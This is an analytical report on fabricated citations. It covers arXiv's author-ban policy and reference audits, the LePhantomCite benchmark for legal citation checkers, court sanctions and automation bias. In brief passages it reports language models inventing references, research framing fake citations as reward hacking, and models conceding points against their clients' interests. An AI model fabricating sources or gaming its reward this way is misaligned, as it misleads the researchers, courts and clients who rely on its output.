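The figures also don't show how many authors are responsible for the false references, which matters because arXiv bans people. One careless researcher could post twenty papers with a single false reference in each. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature he had "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce a substantial portion of low-quality AI papers. If he is right, a few bans could keep out many of these papers. Counting false references per author would help settle whether he is.

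Larger teams had lower rates than small teams and solo authors. Affected papers also tended to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those of comparable work. A larger team may include someone who knows the literature and notices an unfamiliar title. But experience and team size go together in many fields, so it is hard to tell how much the extra people help.

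### What moderators and journals missed

Moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for arXiv, and auditing its reference list isn't part of the job, but they still screened out false references better than chance. Yin examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and estimated that the share of fabricated references in them was 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the false references got through moderation.

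Journals did little to correct the errors afterwards. Yin traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there. The figure excludes papers that journals rejected, because the researchers could trace only published ones. Peer review may therefore keep out more false references than the figure suggests, but it rarely removes them from papers that are published.

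Publishing in a better journal was a limited safeguard. The top tenth of biomedical journals had markedly lower rates and the bottom tenth markedly higher ones, but the journals in between showed no consistent pattern.

People outside the review process are often the ones who notice false references. A hospital librarian in Sheffield found what she called a "preposterous number" of nonexistent references in a Springer journal article (Retraction Watch, 2026). A researcher named Cabanac found a citation that resembled one of his preprints but gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published it. The citation's digital identifier didn't lead to his preprint either (Nature, 2026).

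Errors that stay in print make later checks less reliable. Yin found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but that don't seem to exist. This could affect the audit, which counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A fake reference would pass once enough authors had copied it.

### The ACL conferences

Two smaller studies examined individual references. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe searched 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged references that appeared to cite work in the field but had no close title match in the main databases. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first reference in each that they judged fabricated.

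They found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The proportion rose from about 0.3% to 2.6%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the study. About two-thirds of the affected EMNLP papers were in the main program or its companion volume, *Findings*, so the problem isn't limited to weaker side events.

Their results also show how hard it would be to ban people on the basis of a database search:

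| Flagged references in the paper | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 2,950 | 295 (10%) |
| Two or more | 694 | 172 (25%) |
| Three or more | 168 | 96 (57%) |
| Four or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference that investigated every flagged paper would clear nine papers for each one in which it confirmed a fabrication. If it investigated only papers with four or more flags, it would confirm a fabrication in most of them but miss 236 of the 295 affected papers. Nearly a quarter of the papers with that many flags had no confirmed fabrication, so someone has to check a flagged paper before arXiv can call the evidence against it incontrovertible.

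Sakai and colleagues think reviewers will usually notice a false reference only if it falls within their own specialty. Reviewers often have to judge papers on unfamiliar topics in a few weeks, and organizers may reject a reviewer's own paper if the review is late. Some of the areas with the highest rates, such as AI agents, were new to EMNLP in 2025, and qualified reviewers for new topics may be harder to find. Language models are also worse at citing new work. All ten models tested in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* fabricated more references when asked for recent papers than when asked for foundational ones.

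### Real titles with invented authors

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, screened 113,588 references from 5,225 papers on teaching computer science published since 2021. They narrowed these to 464 suspicious references and searched for each by hand. Thirty contained fabricated information. They appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest US conference, the number of such references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

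Only 13 of the 30 references in Denny's sample seemed to be entirely invented. The other 17 gave a real title with false details, always including some false authors. Yin's larger audit checked only titles, so it would probably have accepted all 17. Yin cites earlier estimates suggesting that such cases are relatively minor, but if the proportions in Denny's sample held everywhere, the total for 2025 would be about 339,000 instead of 146,932. Thirty references from one field are too few to support that number, but they are a reason for future audits to compare authors as well as titles.

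Denny and colleagues hand-checked 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the paper had printed the reference correctly and the publisher's data was wrong. An archive that relied on that data could accuse people who had made no mistake.

### Honest mistakes

The economist Jim Miller thinks a one-year ban is far too harsh. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Grove (2026) quotes him comparing a fabricated reference to driving three miles an hour over the limit. Miller also argues that citing a real paper for something it doesn't say does more damage than citing an invented one, because the invented one is so obviously wrong.

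He is right about misrepresented papers, which are harder to detect and will seldom lead to a ban. But a fake reference isn't always obvious, as the Google Scholar entries show. It can also be evidence about the rest of the paper. Dietterich argued to Nature that authors who miss something so simple have probably missed other things too. David Sanders, a biologist who works on research integrity, asks in Grove's article how anyone can trust such authors to scrutinize their data.

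Yin's finding that rejected manuscripts contain more false references gives this some support. But one bad reference in a list of 40 is much weaker evidence than a chatbot's note about filling in the real numbers. The note suggests that the data may be invented, while the bad reference may only mean that someone was careless with the bibliography. Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers had accepted the affected ACL papers for their substantive contributions. It would make sense for arXiv to treat the two kinds of evidence differently.

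A fabricated reference doesn't prove that the author who cited it used AI. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers had cited. Someone could have copied that entry in good faith. Sakai and colleagues therefore oppose immediate penalties and want conferences to give authors a tool that checks references before submission.

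Even so, anyone who copied the entry can't have read the paper. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspected fake references to education journals, told Grove that citing an invented work shows the author is "just throwing in references without reading the work." He considers a one-year ban lenient. But copying unread references is common. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. If arXiv wants to change that habit, it should treat false entries from ChatGPT and Google Scholar alike, and a correction and a warning would be fairer for a first isolated error.

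### Punishing every author

The policy makes all the authors liable for a false reference that one of them added. At the ACL conferences in 2025, 2.6% of papers had a false reference. At that rate, a researcher who co-authors ten papers in a year and never looks at the references has about a 23% chance of being an author of at least one such paper.

Miller objects that papers pass back and forth between co-authors several times, and that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. But one person can check the references for the whole team just before submission, and confirming that 40 references exist takes about 40 minutes at a minute each. Joint liability gives the other authors a reason to ask who is doing this. Checking whether the references support the paper's claims takes much longer, but the authors should have read those works anyway.

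arXiv makes two exceptions, which Sigurðsson explained to CERN Courier. People whose names someone added without their knowledge aren't liable, and arXiv would generally refer whoever added them to their institution. It also wouldn't ban thousands of physicists because one member of a large collaboration posted a bad paper. It would leave the collaboration to identify and punish that member, although arXiv might suspend the person too.

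The second exception is sensible, but a student on a four-person paper may have no more control over the references than a physicist in a team of 3,000. Judge Robinson could give the five *Lexos* lawyers different penalties because she had sworn statements about what each had done, whereas arXiv usually has only a list of names. Authors could state in the paper who checked the references, which would give arXiv grounds to punish that person more heavily than the others.

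### Can arXiv enforce it?

Richardson objects that there are too many cases. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If 3.6% contained a few false references, in line with the increase Yin measured, about 1,500 papers a month would be affected. Spending 40 minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, not counting appeals. arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who already handle about 1,000 papers a day.

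Richardson also warns that enforcing the rule selectively would leave authors with little to fear. Suppose 4% of the papers whose authors never check contain a false reference. If arXiv caught one in 50 of those papers, an author who never checked would face a ban about once in every 1,250 papers. If it caught half of them, the author would face a ban about once in every 50 papers, a risk that a productive researcher would have to take seriously. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on how often arXiv catches false references, and a longer ban would help little.

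arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and on complaints from readers. The moderators can't check references by hand, because at 30 references a paper and a minute each they would need 500 hours a day. Dietterich has said that arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models but is far from using them, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the difficulty lies in testing and installing such tools, which soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

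arXiv may not need to catch everyone. Sigurðsson has said that some rejected papers are "really really egregious" and that the extra penalties are largely meant to stop the same people from trying again. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner in Berlin, supports the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell authorship of papers. A ban could work well against such repeat offenders, but it would do much less about ordinary papers with one or two false references, which make up most of the affected papers on arXiv.

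Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, argues that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work, and that platforms need to cooperate. His answer is reasonable for arXiv, but the ban could still improve arXiv without improving the literature as a whole.

It is unclear how many authors arXiv has banned. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over fabricated references, but gives no number. If arXiv published the number of bans and successful appeals, authors could better judge the risk of a ban and the fairness of the process.

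It is also too early to say whether the ban has reduced false references. Submissions rose from about 30,000 a month between March and July 2026 to 40,000 in September, and had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026). On October 1, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, but the total still rose, and in late October nearly 4,000 papers were waiting for release. The share of false references could have fallen even as submissions grew, so the growth doesn't prove that the ban failed. Yin's data end nine months before the announcement. A good test would be to repeat the monthly estimates for 2026 and compare arXiv with archives that have no such ban.

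### What journals and conferences require

Journals and conferences also make authors responsible for checking AI output. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to review AI output carefully and holds them responsible for it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, has said since 2023 that authors are fully responsible for the parts of a paper that AI produced. Neither body decides whether to reject a paper, so the penalty depends on the journal.

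The big AI conferences have similar rules, which their organizers revise often. In 2025, NeurIPS made authors responsible for a paper's entire content, and ICML made them responsible for anything a language model wrote. ICLR's rules for 2026 covered reviewers as well as authors, and violations could lead to desk rejection (rejection without review). In 2023, ACL let authors use language models to find papers but expected them to read what they cited. It is unclear how many papers any of the four has rejected for fabricated references. Yin cites the AI detection company GPTZero, which reported 100 "hallucinations" in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, so making authors responsible didn't ensure that every reference was checked.

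Other venues have stated or imposed penalties. Denny and colleagues report that the Association for Computing Machinery may retract papers over integrity problems caused by AI. They also report that some computing education venues list fabricated references as grounds for desk rejection, and that one journal won't let the authors resubmit. Tay reports that Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after it could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references. The British Educational Research Association's journals removed 19 papers in May 2026, and Vainker has urged them to retract more.

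Retraction corrects the record, but other researchers may have cited the paper by then. Checking at submission is better because a false reference can still be fixed easily. The British association's journals already do this through their publisher, Wiley, whose system screens each submission for reference errors and alerts the editors. An editor then decides whether to reject the paper or ask the authors for corrections. The authors are still responsible for verifying their references, but the publisher and editors check whether they have done so.

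Peer reviewers are a poor choice for checking every reference. If three reviewers each spent 40 minutes looking up the same 40 references, they would spend two hours on work that software can mostly do before they see the paper. Denny and colleagues recommend that authors verify every work they cite, that conferences check high-risk papers, and that publishers provide tools and correct their own data. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the important references support the paper's claims, which they can judge much better than a program that only matches titles.

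## LePhantomCite: how well software can check citations

Publishers such as Wiley run software over reference lists before an editor sees them. Legal citations are harder to screen, because software needs the text of the opinion to catch a misquotation or a misrepresented holding. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues released LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short legal texts for measuring how well AI can check legal citations. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for cases, found 84.4% of the errors in the test texts, but more than half of the passages it flagged contained no errors.

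### How the researchers planted the errors

A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers left half of the excerpts alone and planted errors of five kinds in the rest:

- **Nonexistent case:** They replaced the citation with random numbers and a series of law reports that doesn't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183".
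- **Mismatched name:** They swapped the case name or the citation for that of another real case.
- **Wrong page:** They changed the page reference to an earlier page of the same opinion.
- **Misquotation:** They replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms.
- **Misrepresented content:** They had a language model rewrite the statement of what the court held so that it was wrong.

The other 300 texts are statements by language models of what a real case held. The researchers took these statements from an earlier study and checked them on Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. The benchmark contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

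A planted citation to an invented series of reports is easier to spot than ChatGPT's fake cases, which it usually puts in a real series. The planted misquotations are probably harder to spot than real ones, since changing "falls" to "resides" leaves the meaning intact, while the quotations in Hersh's brief in *Fletcher* were invented outright.

### How the agent works

The agent keeps a list of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, and marks each one correct, false or pending. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching the web, or searching for a phrase in an opinion it has opened, and then updates the list. It has at most 30 steps for each excerpt.

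In one run, the excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision, by its Westlaw number. CourtListener had no match for the number. The agent searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case with the same number, and marked the citation correct.

It was right, but accepting a case because someone else has cited it could also let a fake one through. Westlaw and Lexis both briefly loaded the fake *Varghese* opinion from *Mata*, and researchers copy nonexistent papers from one another's reference lists.

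### Recall, precision and F1

The researchers ran their tests on 390 of the texts. They scored segments of text, not whole citations, so a system had to return the words that contained the error. They used three measures:

- **Recall** is the share of the errors that the system finds.
- **Precision** is the share of the flagged segments that really contain an error.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.

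GPT-5's recall was 84.4% and its F1 score was 55.0%. Together these imply a precision of about 41% (F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ 1.138), so about 59 of every 100 segments it flagged contained no error.

Searching greatly improved recall. Without it, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, with a precision of 37%. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with web search and access to CourtListener. It had the best F1 score, 68.8%, because its precision was 76.1%, but its recall was only 62.8%.

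The table shows recall for each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 189 | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

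GPT-5 spent about 39% of its steps searching and reading opinions it had already found, which probably explains why it did best on misquotations and misrepresented content. It also found more than ten of the lawyers' own mistakes in the original briefs. One brief, in *Abbey v. United States*, cited volume 216 of the federal reports instead of volume 276.

The result for wrong pages is uncertain because the test texts contained only about 50 of them, and an earlier summary by the same team gave GPT-5's recall as 18.2%.

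### False alarms in an ordinary brief

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are faulty, probably far more than in most lawyers' briefs. When a brief contains fewer faulty citations, a larger share of the software's flags will be false.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If GPT-5 performed on the whole benchmark as it did in the test, it would find 934 of the 1,107 errors and flag about 1,360 correct passages. That is about 40 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. The same calculation for Claude Code gives about six. Now take a brief with 100 citations, two of them wrong:

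| System | Errors found, on average | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 1.7 | 39 | 4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 6 | 17% |

These figures are approximate because one citation can receive several flags, for example on both its quotation and its page number. But a lawyer who must recheck about 40 passages to find one or two errors has saved little work. With Claude Code, the lawyer would recheck about eight passages, but each error would have more than a one in three chance of going unnoticed.

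Verma found a similar trade-off in a simpler task. Fourteen model configurations received a passage and the text of the source it cited, and had to classify whether the source supported the passage. On legal briefs, GPT-4o caught 79.6% of the wrong page references but also rejected 50.8% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 54.0% of the wrong page references but rejected only 5.4% of the valid citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance, catching 82.7% and wrongly rejecting 11.9%.

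If the false alarms are independent, even these lower rates give a flawless brief with 20 citations only a 33% chance of getting through Opus 4.6 without a flag, and an 8% chance with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few of the flags counted as false alarms may be justified, though. When three legal analysts judged a small sample of the citations from briefs, they agreed with Verma's labels only 84% of the time.

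### Closed databases and wasted steps

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute the poor results for citations with wrong page numbers to a lack of access, not to the model's ability. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

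Free access to official page numbers would improve the results but wouldn't solve the problem. Verma's models were given the cited page and still missed between 17% and 48% of the wrong page citations in briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it didn't support the sentence. Telling them explicitly to check for support on the cited page helped, but it also produced more false alarms.

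Gaps in free databases also cause false alarms. The test texts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. When a search for the Westlaw number found nothing, Claude Code often looked for the opinion instead. That is sensible, but it leaves the number unchecked, so this method could miss an error like the one in *Bevins*, where the number belonged to a different case.

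The agents also run out of steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, which accounted for more than a third of the errors it missed. It wasted many steps, repeating an identical citation lookup on about 40% of the texts. It missed other errors because it stopped early or returned its answer in the wrong format.

Longer documents would make this worse. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per text, and the texts averaged about 3.5 citations, so it needed between four and five steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would take almost 90 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations and would take over 4,000 steps. A firm or court could raise the limit or split the brief, but it would have to pay for the extra steps.

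### Newer models and commercial checkers

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 with stronger models, and the newest models in Verma's test are also out of date. The best software at the end of 2026 can probably do better than these figures suggest, but no LePhantomCite results for late-2026 models seem to be public. A stronger model should waste fewer steps and read more carefully, but it still can't find a page number that isn't in the database.

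Lawyers can already buy several citation checkers. Clearbrief's works inside Microsoft Word and flags missing sources, formatting errors and sources that seem too different in meaning from the sentences citing them, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). It doesn't use generative AI, so it can't invent a case. It could still miss a misrepresented case, because such cases are often on the right topic. ABA Journal describes BriefCatch RealityCheck, which combines database lookups with AI analysis, and CaseRead, which looks for fake cases in pasted text. Georgia Tech researchers announced another tool in October 2026, according to the university's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

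No independent test of these checkers seems to be public. The Stanford study of Lexis and Westlaw products covered tools that answer legal questions rather than check citations. A buyer could ask suppliers for their results on LePhantomCite, which Liu and colleagues suggest public agencies use when choosing a product. A tool can get perfect recall by flagging every citation, so the buyer should ask for precision as well as recall.

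Some bad briefs would pass even a perfect check for these five kinds of error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. They also relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Commercial services track which decisions are still good law, and the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, is building a free version.

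### Checking academic references

Checking whether a paper exists is easier. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are large, free indexes of titles, authors and dates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* used all three, taking a median of 1.2 seconds per reference. Its software gave each reference up to 60 points for matching the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and treated 80 points as a confirmed match. When another AI system searched the web for a sample, it found that all 75 confirmed references were real, but that 8 of the 75 the software had classed as fabricated were real too.

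A reference with the right title, the right year and entirely invented authors gets exactly 80 points and passes. Denny and colleagues found false authors on real titles in more than half of the fabricated references they examined, so this gap in the scoring would matter in practice. Requiring at least one matching author would catch some of these references, but it would also flag correct ones where the publisher's record is wrong.

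False alarms are a problem here too, as the audits by Yin and by Sakai and colleagues showed. Having software search further for the unmatched references can also cause false alarms. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, an AI system judged citations by looking them up on the web. Its searches got worse during the study, and it began to classify real works as fabricated because it could no longer confirm them. A publisher using a checker like this should regularly test it on references known to be real.

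Checking what a source says may be harder in scholarship than in law. Court opinions are in the public domain, and CourtListener has the text of many of them. Many papers are behind paywalls, and the indexes mostly hold descriptions of papers, not their full text. A publisher's software can therefore often confirm that a paper exists but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### Who should run the software

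The filer should be the first to run the software. A lawyer who has just read a case can dismiss a false alarm about it in seconds, whereas a clerk would have to find the case. The filer can also correct a real error before anyone else spends time on it. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup takes one citation at a time. The Free Law Project also offers a tool for software developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A simple page where anyone could upload a document would be more useful to people without lawyers.

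Courts can't assume that filers have done this, so there is also a case for screening filings when they arrive. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts explore such screening, and point to AI tools that Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced to look for defects in default judgments. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises a product for courts that checks citations and flags anything questionable for a person to review. It is unclear how many courts use software like this. The three federal appeals courts known to screen filings with AI use it to check for procedural and technical compliance.

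Slomanson (2026), in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, warns that verifying cited authorities could strain California courts' limited resources. Software with a high false-alarm rate could add to that work.

A court also shouldn't let software reject filings on its own. If CourtListener lacks 10% of genuine citations, a system that rejected every filing with an unmatched citation would turn away about 65% of filings whose ten citations were all genuine. Some filers could miss a deadline as a result. It would be fairer to show filers the cases the system couldn't find and let them correct or confirm each one.

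National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that filing systems reject any document with a citation that has no matching copy. This would avoid the gaps in free databases. But the lawyers in *Mata* submitted ChatGPT-written copies of cases that did not exist, so the system would need to compare at least a sample of the copies with a trusted source.

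Journal publishers are well placed to run the check because one system can cover every submission. Authors should have the same tool before they submit, as Sakai and colleagues proposed for conferences.

### Would a clean report satisfy the signer's duty?

*Park v. Kim* requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, and a July 2026 California case, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, suggests that they can't leave this to software. According to Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026), a lawyer named Floyd used AI to add quotations to an appeal brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to check them, but she thought he had already done so, and some of the quotations were fictitious.

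The court fined Floyd $1,500. It said his plan would have been inappropriate even if the paralegal had checked everything, because he had to review the principal authorities himself. If a paralegal's check isn't enough, a program's report probably isn't either. The word "principal" may let lawyers rely on others for minor citations.

The judges also thought Floyd should have been suspicious because he hadn't found the quotations when he researched the same issue in the trial court, even though they were exactly what he needed and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier. A citation checker wouldn't have information about that earlier research.

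Several courts now explicitly require a person to check citations. From January 1, 2027, lawyers and self-represented parties in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, must certify that a person has verified the authorities and quotations they cite (Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they break the rule, the court may refuse to consider the affected issue, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine.

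Other courts differ on who that person can be and what tools they can use. A Colorado federal judge accepts review by the filer "or another human" (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*), while the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals requires "a person responsible for the document" (*Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). A federal judge in southern Texas requires a person to check AI-drafted text against printed reports or traditional legal databases, according to Drug and Device Law Blog (2026).

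In Australia, the Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions to verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and bars them from using generative AI to do it. The rule has a reasonable basis, since a model that invents a case may also confirm that it exists. But it would be a pity if lawyers took it to mean they can't run an AI checker after reading the cases themselves.

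At the false-alarm rates estimated above, an accurate brief with 20 citations would pass Claude Code without a flag about 27% of the time, and the GPT-5 agent almost never. So a lawyer will usually have flags to resolve, and a judge could ask what the lawyer did about each one.

A clean report is still useful evidence. Suppose one brief in ten misrepresents a single source and the rest have no errors. Claude Code misses about a third of misrepresentations, so a clean report would lower the chance that a brief contains one from 10% to 3.6%. The software is therefore a good second check, but a 3.6% risk is too high for a case that the whole argument depends on. Lawyers may also read less carefully after a clean report because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

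Failing to run a checker could become harder to excuse. Courts applying Rule 11 consider what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, which now include a free lookup that takes seconds. A lawyer who cites a fabricated case without trying one will struggle to argue that their inquiry was reasonable. If the lawyer kept a dated report and resolved every flag, an error that got through may still break the rule, but the lawyer has a much better argument for a lighter penalty.

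## Which arrangements reduce unchecked citations

A citation checker helps only if someone runs it before filing. Courts mainly encourage this by punishing lawyers who file false citations, and the penalties have grown. In April 2025, a New York magistrate judge wrote that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government. By the end of that year, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners owed $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

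Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 587 entries for US lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Among the 158 entries that listed an amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, apparently in the same Oregon case. These amounts include awards of legal fees as well as fines.

Some courts have also suspended lawyers. In June 2026, the federal appeals court on the West Coast fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. On November 24, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson indefinitely, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had cited four nonexistent cases, and when a federal judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages that didn't include them. She had also neglected clients, including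 a couple who won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it is hard to tell what penalty the false citations alone would have brought.

A sanction from one court can also affect whether a lawyer may appear in another. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, describes T. Michael Morgan, whom a Wyoming federal judge had sanctioned over a filing that cited eight nonexistent cases. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there.

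### Why the growing count doesn't prove that sanctions fail

The number of recorded cases kept growing anyway. Charlotin's database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, and 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Among US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October.

The total exaggerates the growth because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them. Of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted in October, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. The database had only 712 entries in late December, so more than 200 of the later additions were probably older decisions. On these figures, courts issued roughly 870 such decisions in 2025 and were on course for about 1,600 in 2026, a little less than double. Late additions will raise the 2026 figure too.

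Even a real doubling wouldn't show that sanctions fail. More people now draft with AI, and Liu and colleagues conclude that courts face more filings, with more citations in each. Detection has probably also improved. Opposing lawyers have learned that they can ask for their fees when they expose false citations, and judges who know about the problem are more likely to look for it and write about it.

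Suppose the number of AI-drafted filings doubles and the share of those with false citations that courts catch rises from 10% to 15%. If filers were as careless as before, the number they catch would triple. If it only doubles, the share of AI-drafted filings with false citations has fallen by a third, and sanctions may be part of the reason.

Every US court can punish false citations, so there is also no comparison group to show what lawyers would file if courts did nothing.

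### When checking pays

A simple model shows what penalties can achieve. A filer who cares only about money will check a brief when:

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of being caught × penalty

For a brief with 20 citations and a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour, looking up each case for a minute costs $133, and reading each for ten minutes costs $1,333. The table assumes that an unchecked brief has a 22% chance of containing a false citation, as it would with the best GPT-4o release, and that either check would find it. Nobody knows how likely the lawyer is to be caught, so the table uses chances of 5% and 50%, with penalties that courts have imposed.

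| Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Worth looking up each case? | Worth reading each case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,000 | $33 | No | No |
| 5% | $59,500 | $655 | Yes | No |
| 50% | $3,000 | $330 | Yes | No |
| 50% | $15,500 | $1,705 | Yes | Yes |

At a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $121,000 to make reading every case worthwhile. That is more than any US lawyer in the database had been ordered to pay by October 2026. At a 50% chance, about $12,100 would be enough.

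There are good practical reasons to prefer more detection to larger penalties, even though doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention, but a fine stops adding much deterrence once it exceeds what the lawyer can pay. Arleesha Wilson had agreed to pay off a $7,500 federal penalty at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. People who are sure they won't be caught also have little reason to care how large the penalty is.

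Detection also removes false citations from the case. If one bad brief in 20 is detected, the other 19 stay before a judge, however large the penalty for the lawyer who is caught. If a court looked up every citation when a brief was filed, a penalty of about $600 would be enough to make the quick check worthwhile for the lawyer.

Better models weaken the incentive to check. If 0.2% of citations are false, about 4% of briefs with 20 citations contain one. With a 5% chance of being caught and a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost of not checking is $6 per brief. A lawyer who cared only about money could reasonably skip the check, but judges would still receive about 40 briefs with false citations in every thousand.

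*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result in a more general model. A worker chooses whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the output. The worker's gains and losses differ from the employer's, so delegating with little or no checking can be best for the worker but bad for the employer. Better AI can make this problem worse for some workers.

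Their model also allows for differences in skill. Someone who would miss half of the errors gains only half as much from looking for them, and may reasonably decide not to look. When two ways of working are almost equally attractive, a small difference in skill can move a worker abruptly from one to the other. This suggests that making checks easier, for example through free access to case law, could change some people's behavior more than a higher fine would.

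The simple formula leaves out other reasons lawyers check, such as wanting to win and to protect their reputations. It also leaves out suspensions, which can cost far more than a fine. A lawyer who earns $200,000 a year would lose $100,000 if suspended for six months. Many people who skip the check, like Cooper in *Lexos*, see no sign of an error, so a larger penalty won't change what they do.

### Automation bias in trained professionals

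Training doesn't reliably make people notice AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

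The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. Checking a citation nearly always takes more work than accepting it.

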